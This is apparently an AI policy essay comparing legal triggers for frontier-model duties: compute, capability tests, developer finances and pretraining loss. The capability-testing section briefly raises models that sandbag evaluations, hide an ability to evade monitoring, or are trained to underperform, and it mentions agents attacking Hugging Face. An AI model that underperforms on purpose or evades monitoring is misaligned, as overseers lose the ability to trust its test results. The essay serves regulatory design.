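To account for better methods, a regulator could instead count effective compute, the number of operations that an older reference method would have needed to produce the same model. A developer that uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed a 10^26 threshold if its methods were four times as efficient as the reference (1.2 × 10^26 effective FLOP), but not if they were only twice as efficient (6 × 10^25). The developer's duties would then depend on a multiplier that outsiders can't easily check and that may vary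 with the size of the run. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

A legislature could lower the threshold on a fixed schedule, say by a factor of 3 each year, so that developers would know the figure years in advance. But the schedule could be badly wrong. After three years, it would have lowered the threshold 27-fold. If the compute needed to reach a given capability had fallen by a factor of 2 a year, the right adjustment would have been 8-fold, and the law would cover many models it was not meant to cover. If the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 10 a year, the right adjustment would have been 1,000-fold, and the threshold would be 37 times too high. A scheduled reduction seems better than waiting for an amendment if it is reviewed regularly, since the evidence on efficiency is too uncertain to rely on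 the schedule alone.

### Testing what the model can do

Capability evaluations measure danger much more directly than training compute does. A law could, for example, apply its duties to any model that scores above a set level on tests of hacking or of help with biological weapons. A more efficient training method would not exempt a model from such a rule, because the tests measure what the model can do.

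The strongest objection to using evaluations as a first filter is their timing. Before training there is no model to test, so a developer can't be sure which duties it will face or how much to spend on protecting the model from theft. A test just before release is too late if the company already uses the model internally, as OpenAI was doing with its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. Heim and Koessler reject evaluations as a first filter for this reason, but they want regulators to use them at the next stage.

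Scores also depend on the conditions of the test. A law with a cutoff of 30% on the mathematics test Apex would cover or exempt DeepSeek-V4-Pro depending on how long the model reasoned. The law would therefore have to specify the reasoning effort, the tools and the number of attempts. A developer could train a model to do badly on the chosen tests. Better tools might also raise a model's score after the regulator had cleared it.

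A compute threshold can cover the period before training finishes, with the developer taking on security and testing duties when it plans a large run. Test results then add to those duties or remove them. Models trained with less compute would need a separate screening test, which can be cheap to run. Processing 100 million tokens with a model of 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, or 1/500,000 of a 10^25 FLOP training run. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, that comes to about $700, even if each operation costs 50 times as much in generation as in training. A thorough search for dangerous abilities requires experts and costs far more, so it makes sense to reserve it for models that do well on the screening test.

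According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan wants developers to measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is closer to a real danger than an exam score, but it is probably harder to test, because a model that is good at evasion might hide the ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that the proposal also includes independent evaluators with access to the laboratories' internal work. They could test models during training and look for signs of deliberate underperformance.

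### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Developer-level tests impose duties on a company based on its revenue or its spending on AI research, regardless of which models it trains. A company usually knows well in advance whether it will exceed such a threshold, and accountants can audit the figures. If California had used such a test instead of its compute threshold, its law would have covered Anthropic's leading models in 2026 no matter how little compute their training used.

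Revenue is easier to check than spending on AI research, but a revenue test alone would cover a supermarket chain that trains no models and miss a well-funded AI laboratory with no customers. A spending test would handle both cases better, though companies can argue about what counts as AI research or move the work to a subsidiary. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, and a spending test could count their spending in the same way.

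The 2025 California Report advised against general developer-level thresholds under the conditions at the time. One reason for caution is that such thresholds might make a large developer do the paperwork for a small translation model that no one could use to cause serious harm. Lawmakers can avoid this by applying duties such as a safety plan and whistleblower protection to the company as a whole, and requiring model tests only where there is some sign of danger.

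The harder problem is that a small developer could train a dangerous model while staying under a spending threshold, because a fixed sum buys more each year. If chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year and the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 3 a year, a developer just under the threshold can afford about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year, or 89 times as much after three years.

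The best answer to this objection is Pilz and colleagues' argument that the largest developers will usually discover new capabilities before small ones do. A law that covers those companies' work therefore gives regulators some warning. This works as long as the leading companies stay large, even if, like Anthropic, they use relatively little compute per model. It offers no protection once a small developer can reproduce the same capability, and specialised biological models may be cheap to train from the start.

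### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki argued that a model's intelligence comes mostly from pretraining, which makes models ever better at compressing text, and that other methods largely put that intelligence to use. He therefore proposed basing shared safety standards on loss. Under his plan, as Kaplan summarises it, each developer would commit to "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not train past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. These limits would be voluntary, but a legislature could also use loss to trigger scrutiny.

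Loss has a clear advantage over a count of operations because it reflects better pretraining methods as well as larger runs. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi (2026), quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who posts as Tenobrus. Tenobrus doubts that loss is exactly the right metric but calls it "directionally much better than just compute," since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency.

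Kaplan replied on 4 December that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks, including that loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The figures come from 凤凰网科技 and Radar Digital.

| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |
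| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 130, 133 and 140 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was the more capable model. The scores are only roughly comparable because Anthropic tested the models in different configurations, but the gaps are large.

OpenAI's history provides similar evidence. If its loss figures are right, loss understated progress for years and may now overstate it. According to thezvi, loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of OpenAI's progress came from post-training. Radar Digital reports that loss has fallen sharply since early 2026 without a matching acceleration in measures of capability. Part of this mismatch could be a measurement problem, since OpenAI used only a small amount of test text and changed its tokenizer after GPT-4.

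Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer can make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's capability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some text that really occurs.

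Subtler changes would be harder to spot, and even a small one could hide a threefold gain in efficiency. On the refitted Chinchilla formula, such a gain at 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by only about 0.017 nats, or 0.9%. If a developer made the model give the correct token a tenth of its usual probability on 1% of the text, and left the rest alone, the average loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.023 nats, which is more than the reduction.

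Even honest developers could get incompatible results, because a tokenizer that produces 1% more tokens lowers the loss per token by about 1%, which is again more than the effect of the threefold gain. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test set. To catch manipulation, they suggest that technical auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. They acknowledge that what counts as manipulation may sometimes be unclear, for example when a company stops training its models purely to predict the next token.

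The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this method carries a greater risk that a model will learn aims its developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic trains models this way in thousands of environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers. If so, a cap on loss would not stop the development they most want to slow.

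They still support the proposal, since developers could add limits on post-training later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. Progress could then jump if the cap ended or someone broke it, and thieves could steal the unused methods while the cap was in place.

Some of these objections are weaker against a legal trigger than against a cap. A company that crosses a trigger takes on testing and reporting duties but can continue pretraining, so it has less reason to switch to reinforcement learning and doesn't have to leave its discoveries unused. Neither a trigger nor a cap would capture reinforcement learning done after pretraining. A trigger also adds a problem, because developers would have to forecast the final loss before training, accurately enough to detect differences of well under 1%. They can probably do this better for their own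 methods than outsiders can, but they learn the actual loss only after the expensive run has ended. For now, loss seems more useful as a figure companies report to regulators than as a threshold for legal duties.

### Joining the tests together

Adding a second test to a compute threshold can widen a law or narrow it. New York's 2025 bill, the final version of SB 1047 and the heavier duties in SB 53 all require that both a compute threshold and a financial one be met. Requiring both protects smaller companies, but it leaves out any model below the compute threshold. To cover such a model, the law has to apply when either test is met.

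The EU supplements its compute threshold by letting the Commission designate models that fall below it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* quotes a 2024 draft AI law by Chinese scholars that also refers to models that reach a certain level in "compute, parameters, or scale of use." Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability evaluations to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used. Under either pairing, the law would need to cover any model that meets at least one of the two criteria.

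The drawback is that more developers will have to deal with the law. A legislature can limit this by making the first duties light, such as a notification and a short set of tests, and adding the expensive ones only when the results justify them. On the 2026 evidence, compute is no longer good enough to be the only trigger for the first duties. It is still worth keeping as one trigger, because only compute and company finances can firmly establish before training whether the law applies.

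| Option | Known before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | Keeps pace with better methods? | Tracks risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes, except close to the line | Yes, with access to training records | No | Roughly, and less well each year |
| Compute threshold with regular updates | Yes, if changes apply only to later runs | Yes, with access to training records | Only if officials act in time | Roughly |
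| Threshold relative to the largest run | Yes, if an official body publishes the figure | Only with access to several companies' records | No; it stays put when budgets stall | Finds large runs, not particular dangers |
| Effective compute | Partly, from small experiments | With difficulty | Yes, if the multiplier is right | Better than raw compute |
| Capability evaluations | No | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, if the tests stay current | Best of these options, though tests can miss dangers |
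| Company revenue | Usually | Yes, from audited accounts | Covers a large company's efficient models, but not small rivals | Poorly |
| AI research spending | Usually | Yes, but definitions invite disputes | Same as revenue | Better than revenue, but misses small developers |
| Pretraining loss | Only as a forecast | Only with a shared test and technical auditors | For pretraining, but not for reinforcement learning | Partly |
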